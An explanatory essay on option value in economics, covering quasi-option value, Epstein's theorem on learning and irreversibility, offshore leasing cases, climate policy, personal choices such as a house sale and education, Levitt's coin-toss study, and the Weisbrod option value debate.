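The 2015 finance paper concludes that analysts should drop quasi-option value and use real option value. Its best argument is that quasi-option value leaves out what the firm could earn today. If the widget firm could sell its first widget for $300 instead of $200, the real option value would fall by $100, but the quasi-option value would still be $227. Traeger agrees that real option value is probably the more straightforward guide to a decision, but thinks quasi-option value and simple option value give a better picture of what is at stake. That picture is useful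 for Ruth because her real option value, 17.5, combines what she might learn with what she would lose by waiting. If her assistant doubts that she will know her mind in a year, the quasi-option value should be reduced from 22.5, while the simple option value stays at 5.

### Oil under the continental shelf

The US Department of the Interior makes five-year plans for which parts of the seabed to lease to oil companies and when. Livermore argued in 2013 that the department would lease too early because it treated these decisions as now or never. It counted the expected benefits and costs of drilling, but not the value of waiting to learn more about oil prices, drilling costs and environmental damage.

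A lease is itself an option, since the company that buys it can still wait before it drills. But the company has good reason to wait for news about the oil price, and much less reason to wait for news about damage that would fall on other people.

The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, had already challenged the department's 2012–2017 plan, and Livermore argued the group's case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the court agreed that delay has "a tangible present economic benefit" because the country might learn things by waiting, such as how to drill more safely and how much harm fossil fuels do.

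The group still lost. It had argued that the department must put a number on this benefit, but the court disagreed because there was no established method for doing so for offshore leases. The department would have had to predict progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and the judges cited Livermore's own article to show how much data this would take. They ruled that it was enough for the department to consider the value of delay in words. The department had done so, and partly for that reason it had put off lease sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort seas, off Alaska, until late in the plan. The court called its ruling narrow and added that ignoring the method might have been irrational if it had been well established.

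Livermore later wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling: why it makes economic sense to wait* that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it left the plan in place. That is a fair account of the reasoning, but the department did not have to change anything. Ten years later, the ruling helped the department in a dispute over a different issue, when the D.C. Circuit relied on it in *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025) to let the department describe the burdens of drilling on coastal communities without quantifying them.

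By then Congress had taken many of the timing decisions away from the department. A law of July 2025 requires at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico by 2040, including at least two a year from 2026 to 2039. In November 2025 the department ordered its officials to replace the existing five-year plan, which had only three sales, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025). BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* lists 34 sales in the first proposal for the new plan, in addition to those that Congress requires. The department can still learn more about prices and spills before each required Gulf sale, but the law leaves it little room to delay a sale in response.

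## Does expecting to learn more always favour caution?

A government planning a lease sale has to decide whether to hold it and how much seabed to offer. People also have to decide how much to save, how far to specialise, or how much to spend on a house they may not stay in. In such decisions about degree, expecting to learn more is sometimes a reason to commit more now.

### Where the 1974 result is safe

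Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result concerns a choice between taking an irreversible step and not taking it. In that case, expecting to learn more can only favour holding back, because someone who has taken the step can no longer act on what they learn. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, calls this result "trivial to derive".

The result also holds when benefits are linear (proportional to the area developed), because the planner then develops everything or nothing. Mäler proves both cases with the same argument.

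But suppose each extra acre is worth less than the one before, and the planner is choosing between developing 30 acres and 40. Either way, she will still have a decision to make next year, so news will be worth something to her. The prospect of news favours whichever choice would make that news more valuable to her.

### The theorem of 1980

Epstein found a general test. Let x be the amount a person does now, and π the probabilities she will assign to the possible states of the world once the news has arrived. J(x, π) is the most she can then expect from the later periods. Jₓ is the marginal value of x, the rate at which J rises with x.

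The theorem compares two sources of news. One is more informative than the other if everyone who might use it, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it. Given some technical conditions,

- if Jₓ is concave in π, the more informative source lowers the best x, or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is convex in π, the more informative source raises the best x, or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x and others lower it.

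The reason is again Jensen's inequality. Better information spreads a person's later beliefs more widely around the same average, which raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one. If the average marginal value of x goes up, she should do more of it.

Epstein applies the test to a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland but can never unpave it. Let x be the farmland she leaves intact. Saving one more acre is worth nothing later if she will then want to pave it anyway. Otherwise it is worth m(π), the expected advantage of a farm over a road on that acre. So Jₓ = max(0, m(π)). This is convex because its graph is flat and then rises, so better information leads the planner to save more land. Expecting to learn more favours caution here even though she can pave any amount, because today's paving affects the later period only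 by limiting what she can do then. More detailed news matters only if some reports would make her want to pave more and others wouldn't.

The answer is less clear if she can restore paved land at a fixed price per acre. Paving an acre by mistake then never costs more than that price, so the graph of Jₓ is flat at both ends and neither convex nor concave. Mäler concludes that no general rule holds in this case, and suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagreed about whether the prospect of better climate science calls for larger emissions cuts now.

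### A workshop that should buy more machines

Epstein also describes a firm that has to buy its machines before it hires its workers. Suppose a workshop owner can buy machines today for £1,000 each but can't resell them. Later she hires workers for the season at £8,000 each. Her output, in batches, is the fourth root of the number of machines times the square root of the number of workers. One machine and one worker make one batch, and four machines and two workers make two. A batch will sell for either £16,000 or nothing, with equal chances. The table shows her expected profit if she hires the best number of workers each time.

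| Machines bought today | She learns the price after hiring | She learns the price before hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| 4 | £0 | £4,000 |

Her best choice is one machine if she will hire without knowing the price, and four if she will know it when she hires. Expecting to learn therefore makes it right for her to risk £4,000 instead of £1,000.

A little extra machinery is worth p² ÷ (64√K) per machine, where K is the number of machines and p is the price she expects when she hires, in thousands of pounds. This value is convex in p because p is squared. When she has one machine and no news, the value is £1,000, the same as a machine costs. With news, it will be either nothing or £4,000, an average of £2,000, so she should buy more. The news lets her hire nobody in a slump and several people in a boom, and those people get more done with more machines.

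This depends on her being unable to buy machines after the news. If she could buy them then for £1,500 each, she should buy none today and about seven if the news is good, for an expected profit of about £5,300. If the later price were above £2,000, she should go back to buying four today. Epstein proves more generally that when a firm can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, better information makes the early order smaller. So the same forecast can be a reason to buy less or more now, depending on the price of buying later.

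### Greenhouse gases and suspected poisons

Several economists had taken the 1974 result to mean that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions more today if they expect climate science to improve. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether this is true. In a working paper of the same title, they adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect better information about the damage.

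The farmland argument fails here because emissions accumulate. What a country emits today harms it later whatever it then decides, besides limiting its later choices. The strict limit is that emissions can't fall below zero. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, thought it unlikely that anyone would want them to. They were more concerned that heavy emissions now would force sharp cuts later. (Pollution controls also sink money that nobody can get back, which is a separate argument against haste.)

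Gollier and colleagues asked when economic theory supports the precautionary principle, which they interpret as a rule that people should do more now to prevent a possible harm if they expect to learn more about it. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage grows with the total amount consumed over two periods. Better science has two opposite effects on consumption today. It lets people choose better later, which leaves them better off on average and gives them less reason to limit consumption now. But they will also act more boldly on what they learn, which makes the future more uncertain and gives them a reason to consume less now.

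Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion is −v″ ÷ v′. Prudence, −v‴ ÷ v″, measures how strongly someone saves against an uncertain future. Better science reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common family of utility functions, risk aversion at consumption c is γ ÷ c and prudence is (γ + 1) ÷ c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same to a person however rich they are, and the two effects cancel.

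Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle whether people's γ is above or below 1. In their simulations, the effect of better forecasts depends heavily on γ. There are two equally likely forecasts, whose reliability ranges from 50%, which is useless, to 70%. With γ at one half, the better forecasts cut today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't remove the toxin later. With γ at 1, forecasts don't change consumption until they are good enough that people might want to remove some of the toxin and find that they can't. With γ at 2, the two considerations have opposite effects, and a small improvement in the forecasts can lower or raise consumption.

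Irreversibility still favours caution in this model, as Henry said it would, but expecting to learn more has other effects too.

### What counts as the flexible choice

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the 1974 result holds more widely than this literature suggests. They point out that conditions like Epstein's are sufficient but not necessary. Caution can still be right for the news a person expects, even when a condition that would guarantee it for every possible kind of news fails.

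Narain and colleagues also question what flexibility means in the case of the firm. The workshop owner can't change her stock of machines later, so a small stock doesn't obviously keep more options open. They measure flexibility by the range of output a firm can still reach. With up to two workers, one machine allows anything from zero to 1.4 batches, and four machines allow anything from zero to two batches. By that measure, buying four is the more flexible choice, and an owner who buys four because she expects news is following the 1974 rule.

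That is a reasonable description of what she gains, but it makes the rule less useful as advice. She has to work out which purchase leaves her more flexible before she can apply the rule, and she still can't resell the machines.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more practical condition, which is that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. The condition fails in the workshop if "flexible" means having less money tied up, because news is worth £2,000 to an owner with one machine and £4,000 to an owner with four.

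Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, found that the effect of future information on today's choice is ambiguous in general. They also identified every type of model that gives a clear answer, including all the classic ones. The examples economists chose to study may therefore have made the effect seem more predictable than it is.

### An experiment with students

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people become more cautious when they expect to learn. Students made two decisions, the first presented as choosing a portfolio and the second as making an investment. Some portfolios left more options open for the second decision than others, and the experimenters varied how much information students could expect before making it. Students who expected more information chose more flexible portfolios, as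 Henry's theory predicts.

In a companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making*, Rauchs and Willinger add that this pattern is also compatible with people who do not maximise expected utility. That makes it more plausible that ordinary people behave this way without calculating. But the experiment used a situation in which flexibility is the right response, so we can't tell from it whether the same students would have bought four machines in the workshop or kept their money there too.

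### How much to save, how far to specialise

Suppose someone has £100,000 to live on for three periods. Her savings keep their value from the first period to the second, but whatever she carries into the third is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. She may find out which before she decides how much to carry over. Epstein shows that the effect of this news on her first-period saving depends on the same γ. The news raises the amount she should save from about £71,900 to £73,800 if γ is one half, but lowers it from about £71,100 to £70,300 if γ is 2.

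In the usual formula, γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending over time. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations and found that expecting to learn could reduce saving only when people were very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, whether or not they were very averse to risk. They regard this as a special case, because investment appraisals normally just add up discounted benefits. That is reasonable for a dam, but a household with rent to pay every month is often unwilling to shift its spending. Still, even this very risky gamble changes her saving by less than £2,000, so news about returns is a weak reason to save either more or less.

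The effect on specialising can be much larger. Suppose a student has 100 days to train for two professions. One will suit her and the other will be useless to her, and her skill in each is the square root of the days she spends on it. If she must pick a profession without knowing which suits her, she should spend all 100 days on one, which gives her an even chance of a skill of 10, or 5 on average. If she will find out after training but before she picks, she should spend 50 days on each and be sure of about 7. This assumes that she can find out without working in either, which is often false. However, expecting to find out should also lead her to put more effort into any general skill that multiplies what she can do in both professions, because she is more likely to end up in the right one.

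Ruth's sale is all or nothing, so as long as she can't buy the house back on good terms, none of this weakens her case for waiting, but it does affect what she should do with the house in the meantime. Suppose a neighbour offers her a strip of land beside the garden, this month only, for 6 points, or £14,400. It would add 16 points to the value of living there and nothing to the price of the house. If Ruth expected to learn nothing, she would sell the house now and have no use for the land. But she expects to know her mind in a year, so she will wait. There is an even chance that she will then live there, so the strip is worth 8 points to her on average, 2 more than it costs. An assistant that refused every purchase she couldn't undo would lose her those 2 points, or £4,800.

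## What if waiting is irreversible too?

Selling the house would rule out living in it. If Ruth keeps it for a year, she can still do anything she could have done today, though a sale will bring her 5 points less. The case for waiting has so far relied on this difference.

The two-period model makes the same assumption in the term E[max(P₂, D₂)], because the decision-maker can still pick either use of the land in the second period. Suppose there is a probability q that she can no longer develop it by then, whatever she has learned. Preserving the land now is then worth

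P₁ + (1 − q) × E[max(P₂, D₂)] + q × E[P₂].

The quasi-option value shrinks to (1 − q) times its former size, because new information is useless once there is no decision left to make. If q is 1, preserving the land is as final as developing it. An analyst who ignores learning will undervalue waiting, but one who accounts for learning and ignores q will overvalue it.

### Emissions and the money to cut them

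In climate policy, both acting and waiting are hard to undo. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a firm that scraps working machines to buy more efficient ones can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two problems against each other. A government that expects the science to improve might allow fewer emissions today in case the damage is permanent, or it might spend less on pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

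According to Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), Kolstad found that if cutting emissions involves no sunk costs, faster learning means lower emissions today, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have expected. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can either raise or lower emissions today.

In Pindyck's own model, a pollutant fades by 2% a year, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, and stopping them for good costs $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year, a figure that changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20%. At a discount rate of 4%, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify stopping the emissions once the annual harm passed $16 a ton, but Pindyck's rule is to wait until it reaches $32. Under his rule, it is therefore better to wait at the current $20, even though the ordinary analysis would justify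 stopping now.

Pindyck calls the lasting harm that early action prevents a "sunk benefit", and it does lower the threshold for acting. If the pollutant never faded, the same formulas would give thresholds of about $10.70 and $21.30. But the second is still twice the first, so society should wait at $20 even though every ton it emits will do harm for ever. This is because stopping commits society to the whole $2 billion, while waiting another month adds only one month's emissions.

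In these models, greater uncertainty always means more delay. This result assumes that every dollar of the cost is sunk, which Pindyck admits may be extreme. It also assumes that harm builds up gradually. If one more month of emissions could push the climate past a tipping point, even a short delay might do great harm. The economist Charles Sims notes that the sunk costs of policy often matter more than the permanence of the damage, but he thought the question worth reopening for tipping points. In models where lower emissions can prevent a catastrophe, the permanence of the damage sometimes matters more.

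A government may also be able to take action that it can later undo. Kolstad's simulations in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. The OECD chapter advises including the extra warming caused by waiting as a drawback in the decision tree.

### Every afternoon is irreversible

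The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. But in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he also warns that every option may involve irreversible losses. For instance, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which bring permanent risks of their own.

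Sunstein thinks the judge Richard Posner overlooked this when he argued that modest emission cuts now create an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein accepts the argument but thinks it leaves out the money spent on the cuts, which couldn't be recovered. Even counting that money, Sunstein favours cutting emissions, because the losses from warming look larger.

In one sense, every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back, and oil that stays in the ground for five years is not available in those five years. People can therefore describe either side of a decision as irreversible, so the description alone doesn't show which side to choose. Sunstein adds that permanence matters only if the loss is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it isn't serious enough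 to need a special principle.

This is a useful check on the economists' argument, but it doesn't make all choices equivalent. If a person loses an afternoon, the next day usually offers a good substitute. The important difference between choices is how much worse off a person will be if they later want what they gave up.

### A buyer who may not wait

Suppose Ruth's buyer may lose interest during the year, and that she could then sell the house for only 10 points, or £184,000 in today's money. If the buyer has gone and she wants to live there, she has lost nothing and still gets 100. If she doesn't, she gets 10 instead of 55. Waiting is then worth

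½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55,

compared with 77.5 if the buyer stays. With a probability q that the buyer goes, waiting is worth 77.5 − 22.5q. Selling now, for 60, is better once q is above about 78%.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If Ruth takes 60 today and then wants to live in the house, she loses 40 points. If she waits, doesn't want to live there and finds the buyer gone, she gets 10 instead of 60, a loss of 50. She is as likely to want to live there as not, but the larger loss also requires the buyer to leave. Unless that is very likely, waiting is the smaller risk, even counting the 5 points she loses if the buyer stays and she sells a year late.

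The threshold falls quickly if she is less likely to want the house. With a 30% chance of wanting it instead of 50%, waiting is worth 68.5 if the buyer stays and 37 if not, so she should sell now if the chance of losing the buyer is above 27%.

She also may not find out within the year whether she wants to live in the house. The table goes back to an even chance that she does, and shows how likely she must be to find out for waiting to be worthwhile. If she doesn't find out, she sells if the buyer is still there and otherwise keeps the house.

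| Chance that the buyer goes | Value of waiting if she is sure to learn | Chance of learning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5 | 22% |
| 25% | 71.9 | 34% |
| 50% | 66.25 | 55% |
| 75% | 60.6 | 93% |
| 90% | 57.25 | She should sell now |

With a buyer who is as likely to leave as to stay, Ruth should wait only if she will probably learn what she wants.

### Children, jobs and a dying parent

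Many personal options run out while people are still thinking about them. A woman may not know whether she wants children, for example. Having a child is about as final as a choice can be, which is a strong reason to wait until she is sure. But her chance of conceiving falls with age, and faster from her late thirties, so she may lose the choice before she makes up her mind.

Suppose she takes five years on average to find her answer and the option lasts twenty years on average, with each event equally likely to happen at any moment until it does. The chance that she finds her answer in time is

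(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/20) = 80%.

If the option lasts only five years on average, the chance is 50%. In real life the odds get worse as she gets older, so waiting may be right at 28 but wrong at 38, even if she is no surer of what she wants. Sunstein remarks that people would do a great deal to keep the option of having another child, even if they are not at all sure they want one. People can pay to freeze eggs to try to keep that option, but this doesn't guarantee a child.

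Sunstein also points out that people have more reason to wait before marrying if divorce is difficult. But this argument leaves out the other person, who may not wait.

Job offers usually come with a deadline. Suppose a graduate has an offer worth 60 to her that lapses on Friday, and she will hear the following week about a job worth 100. If she lets the offer lapse and is then turned down for the better job, she will have to take work worth 10. She should hold out only if her chance of getting the better job is above 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%. If the first employer would wait another week, she should hold out whatever her chances. At even odds, the extra week would raise the expected value of her best choice from 60 to 80.

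In medicine, the risk of waiting often depends on whether doctors can tell when treatment is needed before it is too late. A man with a slow-growing prostate tumour may choose regular tests over surgery. Surgery can cause lasting damage, but a tumour that spreads may become incurable. If the tests will probably detect a change while surgery can still cure him, waiting keeps most of his options open. If they won't, waiting is much riskier, even though he has the same two options today.

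When a parent is dying, putting off a visit is the irreversible choice. A son who takes two weeks off work to be with his mother can usually catch up on the work. If he waits for a clearer prognosis, she may be too ill to talk by the time he gets it. The 1974 argument supports going now, because it favours the choice that leaves more options open, which is not always to wait.

The son's case also fits Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, which comes from environmental ethics. On this view, some losses matter because the thing lost is unlike anything else, and no amount of another good can replace it. Sunstein does not mean that such things are infinitely valuable. The son may still have to weigh the visit against caring for a sick child at home, but he would misunderstand the choice if he treated the visit as a conversation worth a certain sum of money.

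### Students who can drop out

Education shows that acting can create options as well as use them up. A student who enrols at a university can leave after a year if she turns out to be bad at the work or bored by it, whereas someone who never enrols has no such choice. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange estimated how much this flexibility is worth to Americans, who can decide whether to continue as they learn about their ability and tastes. For the average high school graduate, it accounts for 14% of the value of being able to attend college.

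The share is greatest for students of moderate aptitude, as we would expect from Ruth's case, where the prospect of learning was worth most when the choice was close. A very strong student will probably stay whatever she learns in her first year.

Bertola (2022), in *University Dropout Problems and Solutions*, makes a related point about high dropout rates, which people often take as evidence of bad universities. Greater uncertainty makes students more likely to drop out, but it also makes enrolling more attractive because the option to drop out becomes more valuable. Greater uncertainty was a reason to delay investing in a factory, but it can be a reason to start university, because students can leave and they get much of the information only by enrolling.

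Waiting to enrol has some option value too, as long as universities still admit people later. Yang (2025) modelled people who start late, or leave to work and come back. Without that freedom, the total welfare value of college would fall by a quarter. Later access matters most to people who start out less advantaged. This figure and Stange's 14% come from different models and measure different freedoms, so they don't show that waiting is worth more than enrolling. Together, they suggest that an education system can make the decision less risky by letting students leave and by admitting people at 30.

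### Tossing a coin over a job or a partner

People who are torn over a big change often put it off, perhaps for too long. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested this with a website that offered to toss a coin for people who couldn't decide. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, leave their partner or dye their hair. Heads generally meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. About 30% of them had also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed too.

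After two months, 63% of those who replied had acted in line with the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had ignored it. For important decisions, such as decisions about jobs, relationships and moving house, the figure was 56%. Getting heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to report an important change.

Those who made a change were happier than those who didn't, but they also differed in other ways, for example by being younger and less likely to be married. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails avoids this problem, because only luck decided who got which. Levitt's estimates imply that six months after a toss over an important decision, the heads group was happier by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The toss changed what only about one person in nine did. If the whole difference comes from those people, making the change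 left them about 2.2 points happier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.4. Levitt found no clear effect on happiness after two months, and none at either date for the less important decisions taken together.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. In the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt goes further and advises anyone who can't decide to "choose the action that represents a change".

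Levitt argues that people who are truly torn should, on average, be equally happy whichever way they go, so if changing makes them happier, they must have been undervaluing change. Option value complicates this, because someone who stays in a job can still leave later, while someone who quits often can't go back. A person who took that into account would be torn only when the change promised something better than the present, just as the firm in the McDonald and Siegel model should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Those who changed should therefore be somewhat happier at six months even if nobody had made a mistake. Still, two points out of ten is a lot to give up to keep a job that one could probably replace, so Levitt's reading may well be right for many of these people.

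It is less clear how far the result applies to other people. Most participants followed Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were willing to let a coin help decide something important, and the estimate covers only the few whom the coin swayed. Participants rated their own happiness, and many never filled in the later survey. Those who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, and Levitt calculates that this could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. But happy people who got heads were not noticeably more likely to reply than happy people who got tails. Such a difference would have undermined the happiness result most. Friends and relatives also rated those who had made a change as happier.

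The estimates for individual questions are very imprecise. Quitting a job appears to raise happiness by 5.2 points, but anything from 0.7 to 9.7 is compatible with the data. For having a child, the range runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, and six months is too soon to measure the effect, since nobody who conceived after the toss would normally have given birth by then. The results therefore give some support to the rule of choosing change when in doubt for leaving a job or a partner, but none for becoming a parent, which is much harder to undo.

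### The price of more time

For Ruth, "do nothing yet" keeps her options open if she is likely to know what she wants before the buyer leaves, or if she could still sell reasonably well afterwards. If someone else would pay at least £208,000 (20 points) next year, she should wait even if this buyer is certain to go, provided she will know by then whether she wants to live there. She can get a rough idea of that price from an estate agent this week, but it is much harder to estimate how likely she is to change her mind.

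She may also be able to pay the buyer to wait. Suppose the buyer would sign a promise to pay next year's price of 55 if she then decides to sell. In finance this is called a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If she is sure to learn what she wants, and there is an even chance that the buyer would leave without the promise, it raises the value of waiting from 66.25 to 77.5, so it is worth up to 11.25 points to her, or £27,000. If the chance of the buyer leaving is 90%, she would sell now for 60 without the promise, so it is worth up to 17.5 points, or £42,000.

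Ruth's assistant has until Friday. If it does nothing in order to avoid an irreversible step, the offer will lapse and she will have lost this buyer without deciding to. Before then, it should ask the buyer for more time and find out what the extra time would cost.

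## What is it worth to keep something one may never want?

Suppose Ruth's buyer won't wait, and nobody else would pay more than 10 points next year. She should sell, because selling is worth 60 points and waiting only 55. But for a fee today, the buyer will promise to sell the house back to her in a year for 55 points in today's money. There is an even chance that she will want to live there, in which case she would gain 45 points by buying it back, so the promise is worth 22.5 points to her on average, or £54,000. Is that also the most she should pay for it?

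The right price for the promise can be above or below the average gain, depending on how badly she will need money in each case. One might expect it to be above, since the promise also protects her against a mistake she can't rule out. Economists argued about this for more than twenty years, usually using a park as the example instead of a house.

### A park that loses money

Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a park like Sequoia National Park, whose giant trees nobody could replace. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor will pay. If the fees still don't cover the costs, the owner will close the park. This looks efficient, because the visits are worth less than they cost to provide.

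Weisbrod objected that the owner can't charge people who don't visit but would pay for the option to visit later, including those who never will. They have this option for free while the park is open, so they have no reason to send the owner money. If the fees plus what these people would pay exceed the costs, the park should stay open, and a public subsidy may be justified. Otherwise, it should close.

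Weisbrod thought every good had some demand of this kind, but that it mattered only under three conditions. People must use the good rarely and be unsure whether they will use it at all, restarting its provision must be very expensive, and people must be unable to buy it now and store it. A town's only hospital, another of Weisbrod's examples, meets all three conditions, and bread meets none. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, add that the good must have no close substitute. They also question counting this demand only in the park's favor. If a dam would flood the valley, some people may be unsure whether they will want the valley, and others whether they will want the dam's water.

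### The old goat

Millard Long replied in 1967 that Weisbrod had counted the same benefit twice. Suppose a thousand people each have an even chance of wanting to visit the park next year, and a visit would be worth £100 to anyone who wants one. About 500 people will come, so an owner who charges £100 for entry will collect about £50,000. If all thousand people would pay £50 in advance for a pass that lets them in free, the owner could instead collect £50,000 by selling passes. Adding the two sums would value the park at £100,000, twice what it is worth. Long called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus" and said that analysts should use it in place of consumer surplus, not add it on top.

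The owner couldn't collect both sums anyway. A pass that only gives the right to enter for £100 is worthless to someone who values the visit at £100, because paying that much leaves them no better off than being kept out. Byerlee made this point in 1971, and Reiling and Anderson dispute it, arguing that a person who wants to visit and can't get in suffers a loss. That is true, but a visitor who must pay the visit's full value to enter is just as badly off.

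Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod in 1969 by comparing the pass to insurance. A householder may pay £120 a year to insure against losses that average £100, because certainty is worth something to her. Similarly, people might pay £55 for a pass that gives them £50 of benefit on average. The passes would then raise £55,000, and the extra £5,000 would be a real benefit that gate fees don't measure.

Long was right that nobody should add the whole price of the pass to the gate fees. Lindsay was right that the price need not be £50, but only gave a reason why it might be higher.

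### Two futures

Later writers gave the two quantities separate names. The option price (OP) is the largest sure payment a person would make today to keep something available, whatever they turn out to want. If u is the person's utility and y their income, the option price is the sum that makes

E[u(park open, y − OP)] = E[u(park closed, y)].

Weisbrod option value is the option price minus the expected value of the later use:

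option value = OP − E[consumer surplus].

If a person is certain to want the park, the two terms on the right are equal and the option value is zero. If she is certain never to want it, both terms are zero, though she may still pay something just to know that the park exists.

Now suppose she has two equally likely futures. In one she wants the park, and having it open is worth £100 to her. In the other she doesn't. Call the value to her of an extra pound in the first future 1, and its value in the second c. This is the marginal utility of money, and for simplicity it stays the same within each future however much she pays. She pays for the pass in both futures but benefits in only one, so the most she will pay is the sum at which

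½ × (100 − OP) = ½ × c × OP,

which gives OP = 100 ÷ (1 + c). The expected surplus is £50 whatever c is.

| Value of a pound if she doesn't want the park (c) | Option price | Weisbrod option value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | £0 |
| 3 | £25 | −£25 |
| ⅓ | £75 | £25 |

A value of 3 would fit a woman who goes walking when she is well and in work. If she loses her job, she won't want to walk and will need the money more, so she will pay only £25 for the pass. A value of one third would fit a man who will spend his holidays in the Alps if his business does well and in the local park if it fails. The pass is good insurance for him because he would hardly miss the money in good years and would use the pass in bad ones, so he will pay £75.

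A negative option value means only that the pass is worth less to the woman than the average benefit it brings. The pass isn't worthless, since she would still be glad to have it for £20.

### A proof and its assumptions

In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman published what they presented as a proof of Lindsay's view. They concluded that a risk-averse person who is unsure whether they will want something will always pay at least the expected surplus to keep it available, so option value is never negative. A year later Richard Schmalensee, who also assumed risk aversion, concluded that whether option value is positive or negative depends on "the details of individual preferences and circumstances".

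Both sides had the algebra right. In *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, Robert Anderson (1980) traced the disagreement to two assumptions that only Cicchetti and Freeman had made. They assumed that if the park stays open, a person with a given income is equally well off whether or not she wants to visit it. They also assumed, without saying so, that her income is the same in either case. Together, these assumptions mean that the pass guarantees her a fixed level of well-being.

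Suppose a woman has £500 to spend this month, and each doubling of her money is worth the same to her, which makes her risk-averse. There is an even chance that her back will trouble her. If it does, she can put it right by walking in the park or, if the park is closed, by paying £100 for treatment. With the park open, she is equally well off whether or not her back troubles her, as Cicchetti and Freeman assumed. Closing it would give her an even chance of losing £100. She would pay about £52.80 to prevent that, which is the average loss of £50 plus a premium of £2.80 for certainty.

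Now suppose her back is fine and the park is a treat. There is an even chance that she will want to go, and if she does, the visit will be as good as an extra £100. With the park closed, she has £500 either way, so she faces no risk. The pass is now a gamble on whether she will feel like going, so she would pay only about £47.50 for it. Her dislike of risk and the expected surplus of £50 are unchanged, but the option value has fallen from plus £2.80 to minus £2.50.

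This also explains how a risk-averse person can have a negative option value, which had puzzled people in the debate. Larson and McConnell (1988), in *Toward a New Option Value*, show that option value is the difference between two risk premiums, one for the risk a person bears without the good and one for the risk she bears with it. The pass removes a risk for the woman with the bad back but adds one for the woman who wants a treat, who would pay £2.50 to be rid of that risk once she has bought the pass.

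Anderson calls Cicchetti and Freeman's conclusion "impeccably correct" given its assumptions but of little practical use, because very few real investments guarantee people the same level of well-being whatever happens. That seems right, since a park may make up for something that has gone wrong in some visitors' lives, but for most it is probably an extra pleasure.

Cicchetti and Freeman were most concerned about places with a great many possible visitors, each unlikely to come. They thought that an analyst who left out option value there would seriously understate the benefits. If the chance that a person will want the park is p, the formula above becomes

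OP = 100p ÷ (p + (1 − p)c).

With a 10% chance, the expected surplus is £10. If c is one third, the option price is £25, so the analyst would miss more than half of the benefit. But if c is 3, the option price is only about £3.60, and the analyst would overstate the benefit by a factor of almost three. The error can indeed be largest for unlikely visitors, but it can go in either direction.

### Not knowing one's own tastes

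Mark Plummer and Richard Hartman worked out a more general condition for the sign. As Larson and McConnell report it, the sign depends on the covariance between the marginal utility of money and the surplus, that is, on whether the two tend to be high together. In the two-futures example the relation is exact:

option value = covariance ÷ average marginal utility of money.

When c is 3, the covariance is −50 and the average marginal utility is 2, which gives the −£25 in the table. A person should therefore pay a premium for an option if she is likely to want the thing when she is short of money, and expect a discount if she is likely to want it when she is well off.

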